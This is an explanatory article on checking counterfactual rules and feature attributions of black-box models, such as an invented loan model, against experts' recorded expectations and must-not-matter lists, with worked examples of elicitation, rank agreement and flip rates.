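# Comparing counterfactual explanations of black-box models with human expectations about which inputs should matter

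## What is compared, and what a mismatch can mean

Banks, hospitals and courts use statistical models when deciding which applicants to lend to, which patients to admit and which defendants to release on bail. Many of these are black-box models, which outsiders can study only through their inputs and outputs, because the owner hides the inner workings or because they are too complex to read. Each input variable, such as income or age, is called a feature. An outsider can test the model by changing a feature and running the model again to see whether the output changes. A changed version of an input that produces a different output is a counterfactual, and analysts usually look for one as close to the original as possible. A counterfactual rule states one or more counterfactuals, such as "for this applicant, an income of 50,000 instead of 40,000 turns refusal into approval".

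People who know the domain have views about which features should matter. A loan officer, for example, expects missed payments to count against an applicant. Comparing such expectations with the rules used to explain a black-box model is a natural way to check the model, but the result is hard to interpret. A mismatch may mean that the model is wrong, that the officer is wrong, that the rule misdescribes the model, or only that the officer and the analyst answered different questions.

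### Counterfactuals and attributions

*Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gave counterfactual explanation its best-known form. The paper addresses the dispute over whether the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. It proposes explaining a decision without describing the model's inner workings. For example, a bank would tell a refused applicant who earns £30,000 that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. Ideally, the explanation would describe the "closest possible world", a phrase from the philosophy of counterfactuals that here means the smallest change that brings the desired outcome. These explanations were meant to help people understand a decision, contest it, or learn what to change before applying again.

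None of this requires a causal model of the world. Wachter and colleagues let the features vary as if they were independent, because they considered accurate causal models hard to build and harder to explain to lay people. As a result, a counterfactual describes what the model would do with a different number in the income field, not what would happen to a person who got a raise, whose debts might change as well.

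The idea had forerunners. Wachter and colleagues pointed to MYCIN, an early expert system for identifying bacteria, whose if-then rules convert almost directly into counterfactuals. They also cited David Martens and Foster Provost, who had looked for the words whose removal would stop a classifier from labelling a web page "adult". Wachter and colleagues thought this method would be hard to extend beyond text, but Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) called this a misreading in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* and extended the method to data of any type.

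The main alternative to counterfactual explanation is feature attribution, which scores each feature by how much it contributed to a prediction. The two dominant methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many small changes to one case, fits a simple linear model to the black box's outputs, and uses the coefficients as scores. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory. It adds the features one at a time, measures how much the output changes with each addition, and averages each feature's effect over the possible orders.

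### A small loan model

An invented loan model with five features will make the distinctions concrete. Money is in thousands, and the postcode flag is 1 for applicants from certain districts and 0 for everyone else. The model computes

score = income − debt − 5 × late payments − 10 × postcode flag

and approves the loan if the score is at least 20. Years in the current job is also an input but has no effect. The analyst cannot see the formula or the scores, only the applicants' features and the outcomes, and can submit altered applications at will.

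| Applicant | Income | Debt | Late payments | Years in job | Postcode flag | Hidden score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 15 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 10 | Refused |
| B | 30 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 15 | Refused |
| C | 38 | 12 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 16 | Refused |
| D | 28 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 14 | Refused |
| R | 45 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 35 | Approved |

For A, switching the postcode flag to 0 raises the score to exactly 20, which turns the refusal into an approval. Raising income to 50 or cutting debt to 5 has the same effect. Clearing the late payment raises the score only to 15, and changing years in job has no effect. The analyst finds these results by testing altered applications one after another. When there are more features and applicants, algorithms do the search.

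### The world, the model, the explanation and the belief

The comparison involves four things: the world (whether people like A in fact repay), the model (the formula), the explanation (the rules or scores the analyst has derived from the model), and the belief (what the loan officer thinks bears on repayment). Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, connect the first three: the model approximates the world, and the explanation approximates the model. A model is reliable if its predictions match what happens, and an explanation is faithful if it matches the model. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, add a person's beliefs. They distinguish the true boundary between classes from the boundary the model draws, and both from what a person believes about them. Such beliefs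 draw on intuitions about the task, such as the idea that older people reoffend less. Chen, Feng and colleagues note that these intuitions "may not always be valid".

Suppose the loan officer believes that postcode has no bearing on repayment. The rule for A conflicts with that belief, for one of three possible reasons. The officer may be mistaken, if people in the flagged districts do default more often than others with equal income and debt. The model may rely on a pattern that no longer holds, if the flag was associated with default in the old lending records but is not among current applicants; practitioners call such a pattern a shortcut. Or the explanation may be wrong, because the analyst has misdescribed the model. The analyst can check this last possibility for a rule as simple as A's by running the model once more, but it is a real concern for attribution scores.

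In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) used health survey data on 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income ratio, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. One way of computing Shapley values gave body mass index no importance. Another, which accounts for correlations among features, gave it some because it is correlated with features the model does use. They call the zero "true to the model" and the positive score "true to the data". A refused loan applicant needs scores that are true to the model, while a biologist hunting for genes may prefer the other kind. A doctor who expects body mass index to matter would agree with one set of scores and disagree with the other, even though both explain the same model.

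Methods can diverge further than that. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Tan and colleagues, 2020) explains a model with more than 200 features that predicts whether a hospital will admit a patient. A counterfactual-based method ranked triage features highest, LIME ranked the patient's chief complaint highest, and SHAP ranked demographic features highest. Whether the model met a nurse's expectations would have depended heavily on which method the analyst chose.

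A match should be treated with as much suspicion as a mismatch. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, or persuasiveness to people, and an explanation can have either without the other. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that researchers usually measure plausibility by how close an explanation comes to a human one. This compares the explanation with what people believe, not with the model. It also favors explanations that agree with what people already think. In experiments by Chen, Feng and colleagues, participants went along with a prediction more often when the explanation fitted their intuitions.

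A mismatch can also occur when every link holds. Oh and Jin argue that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly reliable model does not establish how the world works, because a model can predict outcomes from correlates of their real causes. An officer may be right that living in a district does not cause default, even if the model predicts well from the postcode flag. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes several meanings of "irrelevant". A feature may be irrelevant because changing it never changes the model's output, because it carries no information about the outcome (alone, or beyond what the other features carry), because the best achievable predictions are as good without it, or because intervening on it would not alter the outcome. A feature can be irrelevant in one of these senses and essential in another. In one of the paper's examples, the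 outcome is whether two fair coin tosses differ. Neither toss alone helps predict the outcome, but the two together determine it. An expert who called the first toss irrelevant would be right that it carries no information alone, but badly wrong if they meant that it adds nothing once the second is known.

### Relevance and permission

"Should postcode matter?" combines two questions, one about expected relevance and one about permitted use. Expected relevance is an expert's belief about whether a feature is related to the true outcome, in which direction and how strongly. Permitted use is a judgement about whether a model may use the feature, even if it predicts the outcome. The loan officer may well think that postcode predicts default and that the bank should not use it.

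Lending law shows the difference between a feature that does not matter and one that must not matter. As the Federal Reserve (2003) sets out, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, religion, sex or marital status, among other characteristics. A lender who found that marital status predicted default still could not reject an applicant because of it. Postcode is not among the characteristics the Federal Reserve lists, but it may be a proxy, meaning a feature that carries information about another feature it is correlated with, such as race. According to Raskutti and colleagues, the competing definitions of fairness differ mainly in the sense in which a protected characteristic has to be irrelevant, so "must not matter" needs to be defined as carefully as "does not matter".

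Survey evidence confirms that people consider more than relevance when they judge which inputs a model should use. Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, surveyed 576 people about ten features used by COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates criminal risk for US bail decisions. Most respondents judged half of the features unfair to use. In a pilot survey, relevance was the most common reason, appearing in 74% of responses, but people also cited privacy, reliability and whether the defendant had any choice in the matter. For example, COMPAS asks whether a defendant's parent was ever arrested. A respondent could accept that the answer helps predict reoffending but still object to its use because defendants don't choose their parents.

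But the two judgements are not fully independent. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues traced most of the disagreement among respondents to their factual estimates, such as whether a feature causes the outcome. Given those estimates, a single simple classifier predicted more than 85% of the fairness judgements. So an expert who learns new facts about a feature may also change their view of whether a model may use it. This is a reason to record both answers, because a conflict over relevance calls for better data on repayment, but a conflict over permission may remain however much data is collected. If experts declare before testing that a feature should never change the answer, it becomes a must-not-matter feature, and the rule for A is a violation whether or not the flag predicts default.

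### Scores and decisions

Most models compute a score, and a threshold turns it into a decision. Attribution methods such as SHAP and LIME normally explain the score, whereas a counterfactual rule, as the term is used here, explains the decision.

In the loan model, a feature with a large weight changes a decision only if the case is close enough to the threshold. Each late payment lowers the score by 5 points. Removing one of B's two late payments raises B's score from 15 to 20, and B is approved, but removing D's only late payment raises D's score from 14 to 19, and D is still refused. The postcode flag changes the score by 10 points, which is enough to decide the cases of A and C, but R is still approved with a score of 25 when the flag is set to 1.

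Fernández-Loría and colleagues built a sharper case, in which the feature with the largest weight can never change the decision. Three features, A1, A2 and A3, are each either 0 or 1, the score is A1 + A2 + 10·A1·A3 + 10·A2·A3, and the system answers yes if the score is at least 1. When all three features are 1 the score is 22, and the Shapley values are 6 for A1, 6 for A2 and 10 for A3. But A3 adds to the score only when A1 or A2 is present, and either of those is already enough for a yes. The one counterfactual explanation is to remove A1 and A2 together. (They define a counterfactual explanation as a set of features whose change alters the decision, while changing any smaller part of the set does not.)

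Applying SHAP to the decision instead of the score gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which correctly assigns nothing to A3. But a different system, which answers yes only if A1 and A2 are both present, produces the same weights, even though removing either feature is enough to flip that system's answer. In another example, a feature can change the decision but gets a weight of zero because its effects cancel out across the different orders in which features are added. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) presents similar examples in which SHAP gives zero to the only relevant feature and non-zero scores to the rest.

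Real loan data show the same pattern as these toy formulas. Fernández-Loría and colleagues trained a model on loans from the lending platform Lending Club and simulated a lender that refuses anyone with a predicted default risk above 23%. SHAP ranked loan amount as the most important feature for all four refused loans that they examined. Two of those loans had 6 and 15 counterfactual explanations, with only one in common. Mothilal and colleagues reached a compatible result on a German credit dataset with 20 features. Changing any one of the three features that LIME or SHAP ranked highest produced a counterfactual in fewer than half of the attempts, and often in fewer than 30%. Changing the other seventeen features almost always worked. Comparing seventeen features with one is lopsided, but the low figures for the top features don't depend on this comparison.

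Counterfactual explanations also depend on the values used to replace the original inputs. In the Lending Club study, Fernández-Loría and colleagues first used averages over all loans, and a large loan amount was enough to explain the first refusal. When they instead used values typical of similar, approved applicants, with the lender's model unchanged, loan amount was no longer part of the explanation. The only explanation was an income $32,568 below what a model of such applicants predicted.

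An expectation has to be compared with the kind of explanation that can address it. Attributions are relevant to the expectation that late payments should weigh heavily, because it is about the score. If someone instead expects that one late payment should never be enough to get an application rejected, that is a claim about decisions, and only counterfactuals can test it.

### The order of the work

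The analyst first records what experts expect and what they would permit, before showing them any explanation, because experts who have seen the model's rules can no longer give an independent opinion of them. The analyst then extracts rules by changing inputs and checks their fidelity, which is how often a rule correctly predicts what the model does. This check should use inputs that could occur in the data the model is meant for. Next, the analyst measures agreement between the rules and the experts, and compares it with how much the experts agree among themselves, since it is hard to fault a model for differing from one loan officer on a point where loan officers differ from each other. If a conflict remains, the analyst runs further tests to find where it arises before anyone decides whether to change the model, the explanation or the expert's view. Retraining the loan model because of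 a rule that misdescribes it would cost money without removing the postcode flag.

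## Recording what experts expect before they see the explanation

Statisticians and risk analysts often use expert elicitation, which turns what specialists know into numbers that others can use and check. Most of what they have learned about it also applies to recording expectations about a model. Each expert answers a precise question before hearing anyone else's answer, and someone writes the answer down. For a comparison with a black-box model, the experts must also answer before they see the model's explanations.

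A study of homicide in the Brazilian city of Belém shows how hard it can be to get usable answers from experts. In *Black Box Model Explanations and the Expectation of Human Interpretation*, Ribeiro Filho, Carneiro and colleagues (2022) examined a model that uses a month of police reports to predict whether a neighborhood will have a homicide the following month. Its 35 features are the month and the counts of 34 types of crime. Six public security specialists, ranging from military police officers to statisticians, each picked the ten features they thought most closely related to homicide and ranked them on a web page. They hardly agreed with one another. The average rank correlation over all pairs of specialists was 0.04, on a scale where 1 means identical orders and −1 means reversed ones.

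Ribeiro Filho and colleagues attribute the specialists' disagreement to differences in career and experience, which may be right. But three of the specialists ranked earlier homicides first or second, with attempted murder right behind, while two others ranked homicide tenth and attempted murder ninth. Those last two rankings could also have come from reading the scale backwards, and a practice question would have shown whether the specialists had misread it.

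The question was also ambiguous. The specialists had to say which crimes are most related to homicide, which is a question about the world, but the paper defines their answers as the explanation they would expect for the model, given its inputs and accuracy. Someone might think the month has little to do with why people kill each other and still expect a model to use it. For the comparison described here, the analyst should ask about the world (expected relevance) and record any guesses about the model in a separate column.

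### From choosing experts to recording two rounds

O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, says four to eight experts are enough to cover the range of opinion on most topics. Wintle, Mukherjee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Reliability of Judgements*, suggest five to twelve, because one eccentric answer can swing a smaller group and adding people to a larger one helps little. They also report that years of experience, specialty and peer recommendation typically don't correlate with how well people judge uncertain matters, so it makes more sense to choose experts who have seen different parts of the problem. For a loan model, these could include an officer who approves applications, someone who chases overdue debts and a credit analyst.

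The analyst then defines the outcome and every feature, and the experts have to accept these definitions before they answer. "Repays the loan" could mean never missing an installment or eventually paying everything back. "Debt" could mean the total owed or the monthly burden. The analyst also has to define strength, because "debt matters more than income" means little without specifying how much each one changes. One sensible choice is the change from a typical low value to a typical high value among the bank's applicants.

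O'Hagan also recommends an evidence dossier, a document that gives every expert the relevant data so that they don't rely on memory. The dossier must not contain the model's predictions or explanations. Evidence from other lenders or later years is safer than the records on which the model was trained. If the dossier consists mainly of those records, the experts and the model will agree partly because they learned from the same source, and a shortcut in the records could mislead both.

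After a practice question, the experts privately write down their answers and reasons. Wintle and colleagues recommend also asking each expert why they might be wrong, which reduces overconfidence. The analyst reveals the answers only after this, preferably without names, and lets the group discuss the differences. The experts then answer again individually. The record includes both rounds of answers and the reasons, so a later reader can see which experts, identified by number or name, changed position and what persuaded them.

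First-round answers are independent, so they show how much the experts really agree. The second round usually gives a better picture of what the group knows. Wintle and colleagues note that discussion after a private estimate typically improves accuracy, sometimes just because it clears up a misread question.

### Delphi, the Sheffield framework and related methods

Several established methods organize these steps. In the Delphi technique, which dates from the 1940s, participants answer remotely and anonymously. Anonymity is meant to stop senior or forceful people from dominating. A facilitator circulates the answers and comments, and everybody revises their answers, usually over two or three rounds. The result is the mean or median of the last round.

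The Sheffield framework, SHELF, brings the experts together instead. Each expert privately gives a plausible range for a quantity and divides it into parts they consider equally likely. The facilitator reveals the answers and leads a discussion, and the group then agrees on what a rational impartial observer would believe. O'Hagan used SHELF in 2014 with five experts to estimate how many long-term health conditions people over 85 in Britain would have in 2035. Training and a review of the evidence took up the whole morning, and work on the first quantity began at 14:15. Skimping on training can cause serious problems. The European Food Safety Authority's first attempt at a version of Delphi that asks for probabilities failed after the experts were emailed instructions that they evidently did not read or did not understand.

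The newer IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) combines private estimates, a guided discussion and private revision. Cooke's method involves no discussion and gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers. According to Wintle and colleagues, this weighting outperformed a plain average in 74% of 73 applications. O'Hagan points out that nobody can say which leading method is best overall, because finding out would require randomly assigning many real experts to different methods and having them answer questions whose answers later become known.

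Delphi and IDEA suit feature rankings because they end with individual answers, which preserve the disagreement that the analyst needs to measure. The Sheffield framework ends with a group consensus, which hides that disagreement, so it suits quantities with a true value, such as the share of applicants with two late payments who default. Pressure to agree can also make a group's judgment worse. Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment in which 11% of participants picked the best job candidate before discussion. After discussion, 67% did so in groups primed for critical thinking, compared with 22% in groups primed for consensus.

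The University of Sheffield says its framework also works with a single expert after trivial changes. One expert is enough to record an expectation, but not to show how much experts differ.

### Forms an expectation can take

"Debt matters a lot" and "A should be approved if the late payment is cleared" are both expectations, but they need different tests. The table lists the main forms of expectation.

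| Form | What it captures | Cost | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance levels | Rough strength | Low | Attribution scores grouped into levels |
| Ranking | Order of strength, without distances | Low for ten features, high for dozens | Features ordered by attribution, or by how often they appear in counterfactual rules |
| Points to distribute | Relative strength | Moderate | Attribution scores as shares of their total, ignoring sign |
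| Direction of effect | Whether a higher value helps or hurts | Very low | Signs of attributions; direction of change in counterfactual rules |
| Threshold | The value at which the answer should change | Moderate; needs a specific case | The value in a counterfactual rule |
| Must-not-matter list | Permission | Low to write, though it may need legal advice | Any counterfactual that changes only a listed feature |
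| Marked passages or image regions | Where the evidence lies in one case | High; experts mark every case | Attributions for words or pixels; tests that remove them |
| Counterfactuals written by the expert | Which change should be enough, including combinations | High | The model's answer to the changed case; counterfactuals found by search |

Importance levels are the easiest to collect. Alfeo and Cimino's tissue-paper experts only had to settle on high or low for each feature. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) used a finer scale, with three fraud analysts scoring every feature of a transaction from 0 to 4. They scored the features separately for each possible reason to consider a transaction fraudulent or legitimate, because a shipping address that matters for one suspicion may be irrelevant to another. The researchers could then average the analysts' scores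 for the six features that an explanation highlighted.

Rankings force experts to choose between features they would otherwise all call important. Ranking a long list is tedious, so Ribeiro Filho and colleagues asked for only ten features out of 35. With this limit, readers can't tell whether an expert would have ranked a missing feature eleventh or considered it worthless.

Asking experts to distribute points among the inputs also records how much more one input matters to them than another, but people tend to spread points too evenly. O'Hagan asked participants in a training course how many medals China would win at the next Olympics. Those who saw a single category for "less than 60" gave it an average probability of 0.077, while those who saw it split in two gave the halves a combined 0.104. The sample was small, but an older and better-known experiment on why cars fail to start found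 the same tendency. A bank that lists mortgage debt and card debt separately should therefore expect debt to get more points in total than if it were listed as one input.

An analyst who asks experts about thresholds risks suggesting the number. In another of O'Hagan's experiments, about 180 people judged how likely it was that the number of Muslims in England and Wales exceeded 8 million, and how likely that it exceeded 2 million. Those asked about 8 million first gave higher probabilities to both. So the analyst should not ask whether an income of 50 would be enough for applicant A, particularly if 50 comes from the model's own rule. It is better to ask for the lowest plausible figure, then the highest, then a best guess.

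Experts may also rate existing rules, as clinicians have done with rules about intensive-care patients, but rules taken from the model show the experts part of what it does. Counterfactuals written by the experts avoid this problem, and people have made them even for images. Suppose the loan officer writes that A should be approved if the late payment is cleared. A single query with that change shows that the loan model still refuses A. Comparing the officer's ranking of the inputs with the model's could miss this conflict, even if the rankings matched perfectly.

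Some background knowledge is worth recording at the same time. *Integrating Prior Knowledge in Post-hoc Explanations* (2022) lists features that a person can change (a loan budget but not an age) and features that vary together, such as age and level of schooling. This information does not express an expectation about importance, but it later helps the analyst decide which altered inputs are realistic.

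### Computing the expert ceiling

The expert ceiling is the agreement that experts reach with one another. For rankings, the usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of features and d is the difference between the two ranks of a feature. The analyst computes it for every pair of experts, from the first round, and takes the average.

Suppose the loan officer ranks the five features in the order debt, income, late payments, years in job, postcode. A second officer ranks them late payments, debt, income, years in job, postcode, and a third ranks them income, debt, late payments, years in job, postcode. The first and second officers differ by one place on debt, one on income and two on late payments, so Σd² is 6 and ρ is 1 − 36/120 = 0.70. The first and third officers have a ρ of 0.90, and the second and third have 0.60, so the average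 is 0.73. A model whose ranking correlates at about 0.7 with an officer's would agree with that officer roughly as well as a colleague does.

That figure is not very reliable. The correlation between two random orders of five features averages zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, so a single comparison is weak evidence. All of the officers' agreement also comes from placing years in job and postcode last. When only debt, income and late payments are ranked, the three correlations are −0.50, 0.50 and −1, with an average of −0.33. The ceiling therefore depends on how many obviously unimportant features are on the list, so the model has to be assessed on the same list as the experts.

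By contrast, the Belém study compared each pair of specialists only on the crimes both had picked, which ignores their agreement about which crimes don't matter. The most negative correlation, −0.70, was based on only five shared crimes and was not statistically significant. The average correlation of 0.04 is therefore not comparable with the officers' 0.73.

If the analyst will compare the model with the experts' average ranking instead of with individual rankings, the ceiling on agreement should come from comparing each expert with the average of the others. It also helps to ask the same experts again a few weeks later, because the more an expert's ranking changes, the less closely any model can be expected to agree with it.

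### What experts say and what they do

Even careful answers may not describe how the experts decide. Psychologists study this with policy capturing. They show a person many cases, record the person's judgments and fit a regression that predicts those judgments from the features (called cues). The coefficients give the weights the person seems to have used, and the psychologists compare them with the weights the person reports.

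In a 1971 review of such work, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein concluded that judges rely more on a few major cues, and less on minor ones, than they think. Three cues usually accounted for more than 80% of the predictable variation in a judge's answers, and the most important one alone for more than 40%, although judges reported spreading their attention much more widely. Slovic and two colleagues studied 13 stockbrokers in 1972 and found that those who had been in the business longer were less accurate about how much weight they gave each cue.

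However, later work by Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty (1989) showed that people could pick their own policy out of a set of other people's policies far more often than chance. Perhaps people know roughly how they decide but are bad at expressing it as numbers. The regression weights may also be wrong, because when two cues are correlated, it may be impossible to tell from the data which one the judge used.

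Expected relevance is a belief about repayment, so an officer who misreports their own habits may still be right about who repays. But a model trained on the bank's past approvals and refusals, instead of on repayment records, would imitate what officers did, and a conflict with what they say might reveal a gap in their self-knowledge. For example, the model could rely on postcode because the officer's own decisions did, even though the officer sincerely denies using it. When this is possible, the analyst can have the officer decide several dozen invented applications, then compare the weights captured from those decisions with both the officer's stated ranking and the model.

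### Does it matter if experts see the explanation first?

Recording experts' expectations first is meant to keep an output or explanation from pulling their answers towards it. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026), 218 people rated six applicants for a job in insurance and finance. With each CV, they saw a suitability score supposedly produced by an algorithm. Three scores were accurate by the standard of an earlier panel of six graduate students, and three were much too low. Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features had affected each score.

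Participants noticed the inaccurate scores. On a 100-point scale, their own ratings differed from the inaccurate scores by 27 points on average and from the accurate ones by 15. But participants who saw the bar charts stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than those who didn't. The charts should have exposed the errors, since one of them showed the final grade as a strong negative for an applicant whose grade was above average. They made people feel they understood the system better but didn't make the inaccurate scores seem any more unexpected.

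This supports asking first, but only indirectly. The effect of the charts came from an exploratory analysis, after the planned hypothesis about explanations had failed. Participants rated applicants rather than saying which features matter, and Hunsicker and colleagues did not measure participants' expectations beforehand. People with firm knowledge of a field may also be harder to sway. In *EXMOS* (2024), which tested ways for healthcare experts to improve a diabetes model, participants mostly relied on their own knowledge to decide which features were important, regardless of the importance scores. Still, an analyst can tell that an expert has resisted an explanation only by comparing the expert's answers from before and after seeing it.

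Expectations also affect what people want from an explanation. In *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems*, Riveiro and Thill (2022) gave participants scenarios with an automated text classifier. When the output matched expectations, most wanted no explanation, and the rest wanted to know which features of the input had led to it. When it did not match, preferences varied more. Those who answered in their own words leaned slightly towards an account of the system's inner workings, while those who chose from a list agreed less on what they wanted. Jönköping University's *How to Tailor Explanations from AI Systems to Users' Expectations*, a description of Riveiro's current project, interprets her team's earlier studies somewhat differently, concluding that an explanation of unexpected behavior should address what the person had expected as well as the system's internal mechanisms.

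Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues (2023), in *Influence of Context on Users' Views about Explanations for Decision-Tree Predictions*, tested explanations that address users' expectations. Their 83 participants first guessed an outcome, such as whether a nursery would accept a child, and then saw the prediction with two explanations side by side. The basic one listed the features that led to the prediction. The other also explained why someone might have expected a different result. For example, most children with good childcare at home end up on the waiting list, but the system gives priority to those whose parents also have challenging jobs and whose health is average.

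Participants rated how well each explanation helped them understand the system's reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 5. In the nursery task, when the prediction contradicted their guess, the longer explanation scored 3.61 and the basic one 2.66. When the prediction matched their guess, the scores were 3.61 and 3.20. In a second task, about customers leaving a phone company, participants preferred the longer explanation only when the prediction had contradicted their guess.

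The longer explanations had about twice as many words as the basic one and included it, so length may account for some of their appeal. Maruf and colleagues also derived the expectations from the data rather than asking participants, and they measured ratings, not whether anyone changed their mind. The results still suggest that the same explanation is more valuable to people whose expectations it contradicts, and an analyst can identify those people only by recording what they expect.

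Asking first has its own drawback, because people who have committed to an answer may defend it. Anonymous answers and an explicit invitation to revise should help. The stronger test would be to randomly assign experts to state their expectations before or after seeing an explanation, then compare the answers. Neither Hunsicker and colleagues nor Maruf and colleagues did this.

### Asking what is fair to use

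Experts should be asked separately whether the model may use a feature. The survey of COMPAS features by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues showed that people object to features for reasons other than irrelevance, so a yes-or-no answer alone loses information. *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, a related 2018 study by Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, offers a useful format. It asked people whether using a feature was fair in itself, whether it would be fair if it made predictions more accurate, and whether it would be fair if it increased disparities between groups. If an officer accepts postcode only when it improves accuracy, that condition can be tested with data, but if the officer rejects it in every case, it goes on the must-not-matter list.

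Wintle and colleagues advise asking experts only questions of fact, because choices about values don't belong to experts in particular. A loan officer, for example, knows more than most people about repayment but has no special authority over what a bank may hold against an applicant. The must-not-matter list should therefore also draw on the law, the bank's own rules and, where possible, the views of people who apply for loans. The analyst should record the source of each entry, because the right response to a violation depends on whether the entry reflects a legal prohibition or one officer's discomfort.

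### The loan officer's record

The first officer's answers, before any explanation, look like this:

| Feature | Rank | Expected effect of a higher value on repayment | May the model use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 1 | Lowers it | Yes |
| Income | 2 | Raises it | Yes |
| Late payments | 3 | Lowers it | Yes |
| Years in job | 4 | Raises it | Yes |
| Postcode flag | 5 | None | No; must not matter |

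The officer ranks postcode last because they think it is unrelated to repayment, and puts it on the must-not-matter list because they would object to its use even if it were related. The analyst dates and files the record before submitting the first altered application.

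## Extracting rules by changing inputs

Once the officer's answers are recorded, the analyst can start submitting altered applications to the model. The simplest test copies one value from an approved applicant into a refused application. If the model then approves the application, that change was enough to reverse the decision. Several methods build on this test or its reverse. They differ in which cases they use, where the new values come from and how they turn the results into rules.

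### Copying in one value at a time

R is the only approved applicant in the loan example, so the analyst copies R's values into each of the four refused applications. The table gives the model's answer to each altered application, with the hidden score in brackets. A dash means the applicant already has R's value.

| Applicant | Income to 45 | Debt to 10 | Late payments to 0 | Years in job to 2 | Postcode flag to 0 |
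|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Refused (15) | Refused (15) | Refused (15) | Refused (10) | Approved (20) |
| B | Approved (30) | Refused (10) | Approved (25) | Refused (15) | – |
| C | Approved (23) | Refused (18) | – | Refused (16) | Approved (26) |
| D | Approved (31) | Refused (13) | Refused (19) | Refused (14) | – |

A feature's flip rate is the share of cases in which swapping its value changes the decision. Over all four applicants, the flip rates are 0.75 for income, 0.50 for the postcode flag, 0.25 for late payments, and 0 for debt and years in job. But B and D already have R's postcode flag of 0, so the analyst had nothing to swap. If we count only the cases where the value differs from R's, swapping the postcode flag changes the decision in 2 of 2 cases, income in 3 of 4 and late payments in 1 of 3, so postcode ranks first.

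Both calculations are correct. The first shows how many refusals a change would overturn, and the second shows how often the feature is decisive for the applicants it could affect. Someone worried about how the bank treats people in the flagged districts needs the second. An analyst who chooses after seeing both rankings could pick the one that fits the officer's expectations, so it's better to choose the denominator beforehand.

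Debt's flip rate of 0 is misleading, because a flip rate depends on whose values are substituted as well as on the model. The formula gives debt the same weight as income, and A would get the loan if A's debt fell to 5. The rate is 0 because R's debt of 10 is close to everyone else's, and higher than B's or D's. Suppose the bank had instead approved someone with an income of 34, a debt of 4, no late payments and a postcode flag of 0. Substituting that person's debt would flip two of the four decisions (A and C), while substituting their income would flip only one (D).

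### Turning swaps into global rules

*Region-aware Minimal Counterfactual Rules for Model-agnostic Explainable Classification* (Gagliardi, Alfeo and colleagues, 2025) describes RaMiCo, an algorithm that turns swaps like these into rules about the whole model. RaMiCo picks several cases that get one answer and pairs each with several cases that get a different one. For every feature on which a pair differs, it copies the second case's value into the first and runs the model. It keeps only the swaps that change the answer, groups them by feature, old answer and new answer, and averages the values in each group before and after the swap.

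In an example from Gagliardi and colleagues, three swaps change the answer by raising age from 30 to 35, from 32 to 38 and from 28 to 33. The resulting rule is that the answer changes if age rises from about 30 to about 35.3, with a standard deviation of about 2 years for both the starting and ending ages. A large standard deviation suggests that the rule mixes different kinds of cases, and they recommend splitting such groups of swaps.

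In the loan model, the income swap succeeds for B, C and D, whose incomes average 32, so the rule would be that raising income from about 32 to 45 turns refusal into approval. But 45 is just R's income. B would need only 35, C 42 and D 34, so it would be a mistake to compare 45 with the officer's estimate of the income an applicant needs.

The rule also leaves out A, who earns 40 and would still not get the loan with 45. The standard deviation can't reflect this exception, because the algorithm discards unsuccessful swaps before averaging. An analyst who reports such a rule should report the flip rate with it.

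To explain a new case, RaMiCo finds the most similar cases among those it started from and applies the rules that came from them. If these rules involve several features, it changes those features together. This allows for some combined effects, although each rule changes only one feature.

### Restoring the original values

The Boundary Crossing Solo Ratio (BoCSoR) works in the opposite direction. Alfeo, Zippo and colleagues developed it for models of brain connectivity (*From local counterfactuals to global feature importance*, 2023). Alfeo, Cimino and Gagliardi then applied it to data from a maker of paper-processing machines to compare its results with experts' ratings (*Matching the expert's knowledge via a counterfactual-based feature importance measure*).

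The algorithm first selects the cases closest to a case in the other class, such as the closest 10% or 20%. These should lie near the decision boundary, where the model's answer changes. The algorithm then moves from each selected case in small steps along straight lines towards its nearest neighbours in the other class, running the model at every step. The closest input with a different answer becomes the counterfactual. The algorithm then restores the original values in this counterfactual, one at a time. If restoring a feature brings back the old answer, that feature gets a point. Features are ranked by their total points over all cases.

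Alfeo and colleagues describe the method as copying the counterfactual's value into the original case, but their pseudocode restores the original values. This difference changes the result for the loan model. If the analyst moves from A towards R in steps of one tenth of the distance, the model first approves at the fourth step, where income is 42, debt is 13, and late payments and the postcode flag are both 0.6. The score there is exactly 20, so restoring any one of A's values for income, debt, late payments or the postcode flag brings back the refusal. Copying in R's values had picked out only the postcode flag. The table compares the two tests for all four applicants.

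| Feature | Copying in R's value brings approval | Restoring the original value brings back refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Income | B, C, D | A, B, C, D |
| Late payments | B | A, B, D |
| Postcode flag | A, C | A, C |
| Debt | None | A |
| Years in job | None | None |

Late payments now rank above the postcode flag, and debt is no longer at zero, although the model and the applicants are the same.

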